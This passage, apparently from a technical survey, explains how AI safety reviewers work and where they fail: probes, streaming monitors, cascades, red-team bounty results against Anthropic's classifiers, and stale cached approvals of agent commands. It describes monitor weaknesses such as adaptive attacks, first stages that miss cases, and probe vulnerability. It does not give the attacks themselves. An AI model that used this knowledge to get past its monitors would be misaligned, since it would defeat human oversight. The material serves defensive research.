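Using a smaller model also seems to lower scores only slightly on ordinary moderation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of reviewers from Alibaba's Qwen team. The version with eight billion parameters averaged 83.9 on English replies, and the version with 0.6 billion averaged 82.0. Both averages are somewhat inflated because the team used whichever of two strictness settings worked better on each test.

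OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-safeguard models reason about a policy that the operator writes. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two sizes. On two public moderation tests, the smaller model did as well as the larger one or slightly better. On a harder internal test, which counts an answer as correct only if it is right under several policies at once, the larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%.

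Operators can set the reasoning effort of these models to low, medium or high, but OpenAI reports results by effort only for a test of general knowledge, where the larger model's average was 78.1% at low, 79.9% at medium and 80.9% at high. These figures don't measure whether more effort improves moderation, and OpenAI doesn't report the delay at each setting. It acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat the reasoning models.

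OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends the models for cases where speed matters less than the quality of the verdict, and where rules change quickly or examples are scarce. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all compute, even though OpenAI uses faster classifiers to select some of the content it reviews this way.

### A probe that adds terms as needed

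A separate language model has to read the whole message before it can give even a one-word verdict. A probe avoids this by reusing the monitored model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where each z is an activation and each w is a weight learned in training. A standard formula then turns the score into a probability of harm. Each activation contributes separately, so the probe can't give special weight to a combination. Suppose that one activation tracks mentions of poison and another tracks mentions of a relative. Each is common in harmless messages, and a linear probe can only add up the two contributions.

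*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula into a *truncated polynomial classifier*. The second-order term uses products of two activations, the third-order term uses products of three, and so on up to the fifth. An operator can fix the number of terms for all messages or let it vary by message. If it varies, the system computes the linear part first and adds the next term only while the probability of harm stays between two limits, a test like Chow's rule.

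Stopping early works only if each shortened formula is itself a good classifier. Oldfield and colleagues therefore train the terms one at a time and leave the earlier weights unchanged. When they trained the whole polynomial at once, the shortened versions were unreliable. They also reduce the computation each higher term needs by raising 64 weighted sums of the activations to the second, third or higher power, instead of computing every possible product.

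The gains were small on average. On WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts that includes many written to deceive a model, the full polynomial scored 88.9 and the linear probe 88.0 with activations from Google's Gemma 3. Gains for three other models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 points, although accuracy on some categories of harm rose by as much as ten points. Stopping early often preserved the full polynomial's score with only slightly more computation than a linear probe needs.

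Additional terms didn't always help, and they made much less difference than the choice of prompts. The linear probe for Gemma 3 scored 97.8 on prompts held out from the training collection and 88.0 on the separate test set. Better training examples would probably help more than a fifth term. As with other rules based on uncertainty, a message that the linear part confidently misclassifies never reaches the later terms.

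### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall in its automated code reviewer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that people bypass a reviewer that is slow or raises too many false alarms. If a reviewer finds 80% of bugs but half the teams switch it off, it finds only 40% across the company. A reviewer that finds 60% would do better if every team kept it on.

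They weigh the cost of a missed bug against the cost of a false alarm. A comment is worth making if

P × (cost avoided) − (cost of checking) − (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm)

is greater than zero, where P is the probability that the comment is correct. Suppose a real bug would waste an hour later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage. The reviewer should then comment whenever P is above about 31%.

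Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation the reviewer could use, testing it on bugs that developers had already confirmed. It caught a large share of the serious bugs using a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. Small budgets hurt recall more on code written by a model than on code written by people, which is a concern as models write more code. New bugs that a longer review might find don't count in this test, so it may understate the value of extra time.

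Giving the reviewer more to read had a clearer benefit. The fastest method is to show it only the lines that changed, but a change can break something elsewhere in the program. When the reviewer could read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms.

### Why unfinished text misleads a reviewer

A chatbot's reviewer faces a similar lack of context if it has to judge a reply as it streams. It gives a verdict after every token or sentence and stops the reply when a verdict is unsafe. Most training examples, however, have one label for a whole reply or conversation. A harmful reply might begin by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then give instructions for it. If every part of that reply is labeled "harmful", the reviewer learns to treat a responsible opening as a warning sign. If it is trained only on complete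 replies, it gets no examples of the partial replies it has to judge.

Frequent checks also give the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, a harmless reply of 500 tokens would have a 39% chance of at least one. Neighbouring verdicts aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a tiny false-alarm rate per token can still add up to far too high a rate per reply.

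Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained reviewers on whole replies, then tested them on both whole replies and text that grew one token at a time. They also built a monitor designed for partial text.

| Reviewer | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, whole reply | 1.9% | 98.3% |
| Same reviewer, growing text | 20.8% | 98.7% |
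| Streaming monitor of the same size | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, whole reply | 6.7% | 92.3% |
| Same reviewer, growing text | 36.8% | 98.4% |
| Streaming monitor of the same size | 2.3% | 97.2% |

Judging partial text barely affected recall at 1.5 billion parameters and raised it at seven billion, but false alarms rose sharply at both sizes. The streaming monitor removed nearly all of the extra false alarms. At seven billion parameters it beat the reviewer that read whole replies, but that reviewer was unusually weak. The comparison at 1.5 billion is fairer, and there the monitor did very slightly worse.

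The monitor learns from labels on individual tokens and on the whole reply. During training, a second component judges the complete reply, with a penalty if it finds the reply harmful but no single token looks harmful. This teaches the monitor how a reply is likely to continue from its opening. Li and colleagues drop the second component when the monitor is in use.

On average, the seven-billion-parameter monitor needed only the first 18% of a harmful reply. An operator can require it to find several harmful tokens before it stops the text. When Li and colleagues raised the required number from one to ten, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. Waiting therefore reduces false alarms, but it misses more harm and lets users read more of it.

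The token labels are crude. Li and colleagues had a language model find the harmful sentences, then marked every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful, which could encourage a monitor to react to keywords. *NExT-Guard* (2026) gives some evidence of this. Human annotators marked where harmful content began in 300 replies, and both Li's monitor and a Qwen streaming reviewer tended to stop before that point. *NExT-Guard* presents a rival system, but the finding suggests that part of the speed comes from guessing.

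### How much streaming reviewers lose

The Qwen team used a more careful method to label tokens for its streaming reviewer, Qwen3Guard-Stream. Several language models generated possible continuations from each point in a harmful reply. The team marked a point as unsafe only if at least 85% of the completed replies were unsafe or borderline and another model, given only the text up to that point, also classified it as unsafe. The second check is needed because a model might continue an innocent opening with something harmful. In use, the reviewer must flag two tokens in a row before the system counts the reply as unsafe.

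The largest streaming version scored 81.1 on English replies, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads whole replies. The loss was usually about two or three points, but the smallest model lost ten on prompts in many languages. A separate test used 813 replies. In about 86% of them, the first flagged token was in the sentence where annotators said the harm began. Detection was harder when the text included a model's private reasoning, which is often long and disorganized. The reviewer found the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of these cases.

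Streaming reviewers also avoid repeated work. If an ordinary reviewer rereads the entire reply after every 32 tokens without storing its earlier computation, it processes about 17,000 tokens to check a 1,000-token reply. A streaming reviewer processes each token once.

A reviewer can also check whole sentences. The one in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) interrupted 95% of harmful answers, at a median of 7% of the way through, and withheld 88% of their text. But its threshold was chosen to stop harm early, and a stricter limit on false alarms would reduce recall.

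A short buffer lets the system repair a reply before the user sees it. The Qwen team tested a system that holds back 40 tokens and, if the reviewer flags the text, goes back and regenerates it up to five times. On prompts designed to produce harmful answers, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a large Qwen model. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or nearly three seconds at 25 tokens a second.

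These experiments, like the ones on reasoning and probes, used fixed test sets. Some prompts were deliberately deceptive, but nobody adapted them to the particular reviewer, as a determined attacker would. Qwen and OpenAI were also testing their own products. The Qwen team warns that targeted attacks may defeat its reviewers and that the streaming version may struggle with ambiguous openings. *FreoStream* (2026) lists false alarms on sensitive but harmless text and vulnerability to attacks as the main weaknesses of existing streaming reviewers.

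### Live video

In September 2026, Runway, a company that makes AI video tools, described a reviewer for live generated video in *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026). The system checks the user's prompt first, then sends frames to a fast reviewer while the video plays and halts the stream if it finds a problem. Runway calls this synchronous moderation, but viewers see the frames before the verdict arrives, so it works like the asynchronous text filters that AWS and Microsoft offer. The system checks the whole video again before the user can download or share it, because a frame that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context.

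The live review takes less than half a second on average. In Runway's tests, the prompt check stopped the most problematic content, but borderline prompts sometimes produced prohibited images that were briefly visible. McDowell says this exposure lasted less than a second in one passage and less than half a second in another.

The review time is an average and Runway gives no tail latency, so neither figure is a maximum. Runway also doesn't report how often the system samples a frame. If it checked one frame a second and each review took half a second, prohibited content could stay on screen for a second and a half, or longer if the reviewer missed the first bad frame. Runway publishes no recall or false positive rate either, so we can't tell how much prohibited content the reviewer misses or how many harmless streams it interrupts.

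## Experiments on cheap reviewers backed by expensive ones

A reviewer that makes too many mistakes to block anything by itself can still serve as the first stage of a cascade, where a better reviewer checks whatever it flags. Since 2025 several groups have tested probes in this role, mostly to stop people from getting dangerous instructions out of language models. They found very large savings, often with no measurable loss of accuracy on fixed test sets. The evidence on determined attackers is much more limited and comes mainly from Anthropic, whose testers found 21 serious weaknesses across four systems.

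### How a probe works

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand activations, which the next layer uses. To train a linear probe, researchers run labelled examples through the model, record the activations, and adjust the probe's weights, but not the model's, until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low.

A probe needs very little compute because it reuses these activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) work out an example for a version of Google's Gemma 3, which they assume has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate reviewer with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. Only someone who can read the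 model's activations, usually whoever runs the model, can use a probe this way.

The probe scores each token, and the system must combine these scores into one for the whole text. A plain average works badly on long texts. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token message score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.01. The system instead keeps a running average, which gives half its weight to the newest token's score and half to the previous running average, and uses the highest value it reaches. In the same message, that value is 0.999 if the ten tokens are next to each other. However, a long harmless text has many more chances than a short one to produce a high value.

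### The first tests of probes in cascades

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes reviewers that were trained at Anthropic to recognise requests for help with biological weapons. The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 from people who had tried to break earlier safeguards, and many of its harmless prompts looked dangerous.

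A probe with a running average used about 0.1% as much compute as the guarded model. It performed better than a separate reviewer that used 2%, but worse than one that used 9%. Retraining only the last layer of a copy of the guarded model, at about 4%, worked roughly as well as a separate reviewer at 25%. These compute figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

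They then put each low-compute reviewer in front of one as large as the guarded model. The system allowed anything that scored below the first stage's threshold and sent the rest to the large reviewer. Putting either the probe or the single retrained layer first cut compute by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance. According to the formula for two-stage compute, the probe has to escalate slightly less than 10% of harmless prompts to save that much. The retrained layer has to escalate less than 6%, because it uses more compute itself.

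McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used a different method to choose which cases to escalate. Their probe reads one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to identify "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained it on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested it on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health discussions and requests for harmful help. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled half the cases in each test dataset as high-stakes, and human checkers agreed with 86.7% of its labels.

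The probe did about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using about a millionth of the compute. The comparison uses AUROC, the chance that a random high-stakes case scores higher than a random low-stakes one, and the probe reached 0.91. It did worse at strict thresholds, catching 43% of high-stakes cases when false positives were limited to 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model.

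For the cascade, McKenzie and colleagues ranked cases by probe score, sent those nearest the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. With one fine-tuned model as the second stage, escalating 40% of cases worked as well as escalating all of them, a 2.5-fold saving. Savings of two to three times were typical for second stages that outperformed the probe. These savings are much smaller than Anthropic's because the cascade escalates many more cases.

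This rule would probably fail in live traffic. When half the cases are high-stakes, the two groups meet in the middle of the ranking. If only one case in 1,000 is high-stakes, the middle is almost entirely ordinary messages, and the high-stakes cases are mostly near the top, where the rule doesn't escalate them. An operator would have to centre the escalated band on the decision threshold instead.

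### Why two stages can beat the better one alone

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that their cascade sometimes did slightly better than the large reviewer alone, even though the large reviewer was much better than the first stage. This is possible when the two make different mistakes.

In an invented example, a large reviewer alone has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and a looser threshold would raise these to 95% and 4%. A first stage placed in front of it has 99% recall and a 10% false positive rate. If the two stages' errors are independent, the cascade with the looser threshold has 94% recall and only a 0.4% false positive rate, which beats the large reviewer at its original threshold on both measures. But if the first stage flags every harmless case that the large reviewer would flag, the false positive rate stays at 4% and the cascade loses that advantage. Cunningham,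 Peng and colleagues explain their result the same way, saying that the first stage removed many more of the large reviewer's false alarms than of its correct detections.

Probes and separate reviewers seem to make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe's results by adding a one-billion-parameter language model that performed worse than the probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how a probe and two separate reviewers ranked a collection of attack attempts. The two separate reviewers' rankings correlated more with each other than the probe's ranking did with a separate reviewer's. Combining the probe with one separate reviewer also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate reviewers, and cost less to run. They measured the correlation only on attacks, so it is better evidence about misses than about false alarms.

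The one exception in McKenzie and colleagues' tests was the strongest second stage, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which the cascade never beat. The probe reads this model's activations, so the two may share more errors, though a very strong second stage also leaves less room for improvement.

### Anthropic's four systems

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's reviewers for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their name comes from the "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed, which language models use to generate the training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems:

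- The *last-generation* system has one reviewer for the user's prompt and a smaller one for the reply.
- The *exchange classifier* is a single reviewer that reads the reply together with the prompt. It costs more because a larger model now reads the replies.
- The *two-stage cascade* puts a model about one third the size in front of a newer exchange classifier and escalates about 10% of traffic.
- The *production-grade* system replaces that first stage with a linear probe and escalates about 5.5%.

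Anthropic paid outside testers to look for ways past each system. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high for detail as one from an unguarded model.

| System | Relative compute overhead | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
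| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The costs fit the formula well. If the cascade's second stage costs one unit per exchange, the first costs about 0.33, and escalating 10% of exchanges adds 0.10, for a total of 0.43. The first stage accounts for 0.33/0.43, or 77%, of that total, the same share Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. A total of 27.8 implies that running the second stage on everything would cost about 64 on the table's scale. Since the probe costs almost nothing, escalating 5.5% of traffic should cost 5.5% of 64, or 3.5, which also matches.

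The probe saved so much because the first stage accounted for 77% of the two-stage cascade's compute. Escalating nothing would have cut the total by only 23%. Using a first stage that needed almost no compute cut the total to less than a quarter, and the lower escalation rate nearly halved what was left.

The cascade accounts for less of the earlier fall in cost from 150 to 27.8. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, the updated second-stage classifier would have cut the cost about threefold by itself, partly through more efficient software. That leaves a factor of about two for the cascade.

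Like other streaming reviewers, the probe has to score unfinished exchanges, although it is trained on labels for whole ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger a refusal. In training, they also gave the most weight to the passages the probe scored as most suspicious. As a result, a harmless opening to a harmful reply has little effect on training, while a high score in a harmless reply has a large effect.

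They tested the probe on about 7,000 stored attack exchanges from people whose work was not in the training data. Only about 1.4% of attacks got past it, nearly as few as got past a separate reviewer built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the reviewer did. On the same attacks, a cascade of the two beat the separate reviewer alone at a hundredth of the cost. A saving that large requires an escalation rate of about 1%. At the 5.5% seen in live traffic, the cascade cuts the cost about 18-fold compared with running the second stage on everything.

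In the production-grade system, the probe helps to decide the escalated cases as well as selecting them:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, so a score of zero means a 50% probability of harm, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Suppose the probe gives a score of 3 (95%) and the second-stage classifier gives −1 (27%). The final score is 1.2 (77%). A cascade that used only the second stage's score would treat this exchange as probably harmless. Combining the scores keeps the probe's evidence, which is useful if the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

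The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a *shadow deployment* on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system judges live traffic but its verdicts have no effect. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 5,500 and the system would have refused about 50, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a total overhead of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic and a refusal rate 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%. The new rate is only about a third lower than that of the rebuilt last-generation system in the table, which refused 0.073%, and the two systems in between refused slightly less than the new one. Anthropic describes all the refused queries as harmless, but some of the refusals were presumably correct.

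### Whether staging weakens the defence

The results don't show whether the two-stage cascade is less robust than the exchange classifier. Their rates of vulnerabilities per attempt were almost the same, but one rate comes from five vulnerabilities and the other from two. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the cascade's rate to the exchange classifier's runs from about one sixth to ten, so the cascade could be several times stronger or weaker.

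Testers took 33 hours on average to find each of the cascade's weaknesses, and an estimated 50 to 65 hours for each of the exchange classifier's two. The exchange classifier's one universal attack, which answered all eight questions, took 100 hours. Its other vulnerability must have taken less than 30, because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe the 30 hours needed to find the production-grade system's only vulnerability as the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. Comparing the cascade's average with the 100-hour attack alone therefore makes the cascade look worse than it should. The cascade still does worse on the estimated averages, but the evidence consists of seven self-reported discovery times.

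No tester in the bounty program found an attack on the cascade that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail. Experts outside the program found universal attacks, with substantial effort and automated tools, but the table doesn't include them.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also changed the test conditions for the two cascades. They replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and showed testers sample questions with the marking criteria. These changes probably helped attackers, so the cascades may be stronger than their results suggest. But testers no longer had to use up credits, which may have encouraged careless attempts and lowered the rate per attempt. The systems also protected different models, Sonnet 4.5 for the production-grade system and Opus 4 for the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade.

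A more serious problem is that the cascade's second stage was built from a newer model than the exchange classifier. If the newer model is better at spotting attacks, it could have offset the attacks that the first stage let through. To measure the effect of staging alone, testers would have to attack the same second stage with and without a first stage, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report no such test.

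The production-grade system has the best record of the four, but that too could be partly luck. If it were as weak as the last-generation system, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding no more than one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it were as strong as the two-stage cascade, the chance would have been about 48%. Both figures assume that testers find vulnerabilities independently. The results are consistent with staging causing no loss of robustness, but also with a substantial loss.

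### Very long prompts

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cut their stored attacks to at most 20,000 tokens. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested its cyberattack probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all harmless code. The team trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones as well took 22 times the resources.

| Reviewer | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
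|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens (20-part version) | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses the highest average over ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate language model | 0.7% | 6.1% |

On short attacks, the same attention probe missed only 10%. An operator who tested it only on short prompts would therefore not learn that it fails on long ones. The team selected the fourth probe in the table for further tests. It takes weighted averages over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest, so a short harmful passage still stands out but a single odd token usually doesn't.

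They then tested their two-threshold cascade with Flash as the second stage. When it escalated 8% of prompts, its weighted error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone. With less escalation, it still matched or beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Past a certain point, escalating more prompts made the results worse. They chose the best settings using the test data, which tends to make a system look better than it is, and the error bars are wide enough that the ranking could change.

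The probe and Flash also failed on different attacks. On a set of known attack methods, the selected probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. On requests that another language model had disguised, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. The probe's figures are based on a single threshold. A cascade's lower threshold is below that one, so it would escalate the misses that scored between the two, but not those that scored lower.

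### Escalating by expected benefit

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* avoids some of this waste by using a second probe to predict how much the expensive model would help. Pona and colleagues tested it on four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets. Their probes read a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and the second stage was a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. With escalation capped at 35%, the method improved AUROC by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.8 points over McKenzie and colleagues' rule.

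The two rules escalated different kinds of conversations. With escalation limited to 20%, the uncertainty rule escalated 35% of the conversations about using software tools, where the second stage helped least on average, but only 11% of those about online harm, where it helped most. The benefit rule escalated 7.5% and 32%, respectively. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.33 with the true benefit, so even a rough estimate of benefit seems more useful than uncertainty.

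Pona and colleagues also tested a second stage that was usually worse than the probe. A rule that must use its whole budget does badly in this setting because it often replaces good verdicts with bad ones. The benefit rule found the minority of cases where the second stage helped, and it escalated only about 35% of cases even when the limit was 80%. At a limit of 35%, it was 6.6 points more accurate than the uncertainty rule.

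The method can also set its threshold so that accuracy stays above a chosen minimum at a chosen confidence level. Pona and colleagues required at least 80% accuracy with 90% confidence and repeated the test on 500 random splits of the data. The method returned a threshold that missed the 80% minimum in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% when they accepted any threshold that looked good enough on the sample. It also escalated more cases (45% instead of 21%), and in about a third of trials it couldn't certify any threshold. The guarantee holds only if live traffic resembles the data used to set the threshold.

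*D²-Monitor* (2026) uses another escalation signal for diffusion language models, which refine a draft over many steps instead of writing one token after another. A lightweight probe scores each step, and a more complex probe takes over if the first was uncertain on enough of them. Repeated uncertainty can therefore escalate a case even if no single score would have.

### Reviewing with the drafting module

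Many recent language models use *speculative decoding* to generate text faster. A small module drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) turns this module into a reviewer. It adds one to five trained vectors to the end of the text, runs the module on them, and passes the result to a linear classifier. The module has already stored its computation for the rest of the text, and the paper reports that each additional reviewer adds less than 1% overhead.

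The drafting module can relate words in different parts of a text, while a simple linear probe can do so only through what the main model has already computed. On 500 prompts in several languages, half of them unsafe, the best version of the module for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. A Google-style probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens reached 77.8% on the same Qwen model and did better than the drafting module on two smaller models.

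The ranking changed on prompts from another collection. With the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Google-style probe fell from 80.5% to 69.0%, while a version of the new reviewer rose from 78.2% to 79.0%. This result covers only one model and one change of dataset, but it suggests that the best reviewer on familiar data may be a poor choice for live traffic. The method also depends on a good drafting module. With a MiniCPM model, whose module was added later, accuracy was only about 65%.

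Zhang and colleagues tested the reviewer without a second stage. What matters for a first stage is how many harmful prompts the reviewer would catch if an operator set a loose threshold and escalated 5% of traffic, and accuracy on balanced data doesn't show that.

### Changing traffic and adaptive attackers

A threshold that gives one error rate on test data can give another in use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the reviewers in their first three systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but the systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of live traffic. A threshold can also cause more refusals than expected, and the right threshold can change as users bring new topics.

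*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) shows how much new topics can matter in a related problem, choosing which language model should answer a request. It compares the model that looked safest on past data with the best choice in hindsight. The model chosen from past data produced harmful output 0.3 to 3 percentage points more often when new requests came from familiar categories, and 4.5 to 11.3 points more often when they came from unfamiliar ones.

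Drift can also remove the savings. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), a cheap stage placed directly before an expensive one saves money only if the share of cases it settles is larger than its cost divided by the cost of the next stage. Anthropic's two-stage cascade was well above this threshold, since its first stage cost a third as much as the second and settled 90% of traffic. A probe almost always exceeds the threshold, but a rise in its escalation rate can still overload the second stage and cause timeouts.

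McKenzie and colleagues raised their probe's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94 with only 32 labelled cases from the new setting, and to more than 0.97 with 256. An operator could regularly label a small sample of traffic, including cases that the first stage allowed, because any it missed will be among them.

Attackers are harder to plan for because they look for whatever the first stage misses. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a cascade may be easier to attack than its second stage alone. Their tests used attacks written by people who had no knowledge of the probes. Pona and colleagues also used fixed test sets, as did Zhang and colleagues. The Google DeepMind team reports that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

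*Constitutional Classifiers++* is the main exception, because its testers could attack the complete system repeatedly. But they attacked it from outside, so the results don't show how well the probe would resist someone who could see its scores. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. McKenzie and colleagues are more cautious, noting that linear probes are known to be vulnerable to targeted attacks, although these often require access to the model's internals. Outside attackers usually lack that access unless the model has been openly released.

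## Reusing an earlier verdict: when it is valid and what tests show

A verdict cache saves time by reusing an earlier verdict on the assumption that it still applies. That depends on the item, its context, the policy in force and the time, but a cache key records only some of these.

The command "rm -rf build" deletes a folder called "build" without asking for confirmation. In many projects that folder holds only compiled files, which the programmer can recreate in a minute, but in another project it might hold hand-written scripts that nobody has saved anywhere else. A reviewer that looked inside the folder would allow the command in the first case and block it in the second. If the cache key is only the text of the command, both projects get whichever verdict the system stored first. Adding the project's name to the key would give each project its own verdict, but the system would still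 allow the command in the first project if somebody later put unsaved scripts in the folder.

An approval like this is *context-insensitive*, and the standing permission rules that many users of coding agents write are a cruder version. Suppose 1,000 cases share a key and 20 of them are harmful. A stored "allow" misses all 20, and a stored "block" wrongly blocks the other 980. A better reviewer can't fix this because it never reviews the later cases, so the key itself has to separate harmful cases from harmless ones.

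A harmless command and a harmful one can have identical text. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a command that reads a stored password on Kubernetes, a system for managing servers. An engineer repairing a faulty program and a thief collecting passwords can both issue it. To distinguish the two, the cache key would also need some evidence of purpose, such as the user's original request. But people phrase requests in many ways, so a key that includes the request will seldom match an earlier one.

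### Exact, normalised and similarity keys

An exact key matches only identical cases. A normalised key first removes differences that the operator considers irrelevant, such as extra spaces. A similarity key uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and matches two texts if their embeddings are close enough.

NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache* describes a normalised cache in NeMo Guardrails, a software library for adding safety reviewers to chatbots. The cache can store the results of NVIDIA's reviewers for unsafe content, off-topic requests and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). The library replaces each run of spaces and line breaks with a single space, then uses a hash (a short fingerprint) of the resulting text as the key. This is harmless for most prose, but in Python code, indentation can determine whether a line runs, so two programs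 that behave differently can get the same key.

When NVIDIA's cache is full, it discards the entry used least often. The documentation describes no expiry time, so a popular verdict could last until the library restarts. A wrong verdict does more damage the more often it is reused, and frequent reuse also makes the cache less likely to discard it.

Similarity keys match far more cases, but similar texts often need different verdicts. "Pay invoice 1043" and "Pay invoice 1034" probably have very similar embeddings, but one invoice may be fraudulent. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) examined 45,000 cases from a classification benchmark and found that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily. A threshold strict enough to exclude nearly all the incorrect matches would also exclude many of the correct ones.

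Some verdicts barely depend on context. A file containing known malware is dangerous on almost any computer, and banks of prohibited images, such as Meta's, likewise assume that a verdict on an image will hold when the image reappears. Exact or near-exact matching suits these cases much better than it suits an agent's commands, whose effects depend on where and when they run.

### How approvals go stale

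Even a key that is perfect on the day of the review can fail later. Suppose that approved things turn harmful at a constant rate λ and stay harmful. After time t, a share e^(−λt) is still safe and the remaining 1 − e^(−λt) is not. If the system reuses verdicts evenly until an expiry time T, the share of reused approvals that are stale is the average of that second quantity from 0 to T:

stale share = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

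The stale share is about 5% when λT = 0.1 and 37% when λT = 1. When λT is small, the share is roughly λT/2, so halving the expiry time halves it.

When harm is rare, even a small share of stale verdicts can cause most of the wrong approvals. Suppose one case in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer catches 90% of them. About one approval in 10,000 is then wrong from the start. If approved things turn harmful at 0.01% a day and verdicts last 30 days, about 15 reused approvals in 10,000 are stale. Staleness would then cause 15 times as many wrong approvals as the reviewer's own mistakes, and the operator would have to cut the expiry time to two days to make the two equal.

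The formula assumes that reuse is spread evenly over time. If most reuse happens soon after the review, the stale share is lower. It is higher if an attacker waits for an approval and then changes what was approved, as can happen with a website that has passed a blocklist's check. An entry's age also has to be counted from its last review, because if every use resets it, an entry that is used often enough never expires.

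A system can discard a verdict as soon as something relevant changes, instead of waiting for it to expire. Putting a file's hash in the cache key does this automatically, because any edit changes the hash. But the system has to be able to detect the change. It can hash a file on the user's computer, but it may be unable to predict what a third-party server will send tomorrow. An expiry time is a fallback for changes the system can't detect.

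### Why wrong approvals last

A cache can leave the average number of errors unchanged and still make a very large number of errors much more likely. Suppose a reviewer is wrong 1% of the time and a system handles 10,000 cases. If it reviews each one separately and the errors are independent, it will make about 100 errors, nearly always between 70 and 130. Now suppose it reviews only 100 cases and reuses each verdict 100 times. The expected number of errors is still 100, but there is a 37% chance of none at all and a 26% chance of 200 or more.

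This exaggerates the difference, because a reviewer often repeats its mistakes when it sees the same input again, as Na's repeated runs of a reasoning reviewer suggest. Reusing a verdict does more damage when a new review would use something new, such as a changed file, a revised policy or a better model.

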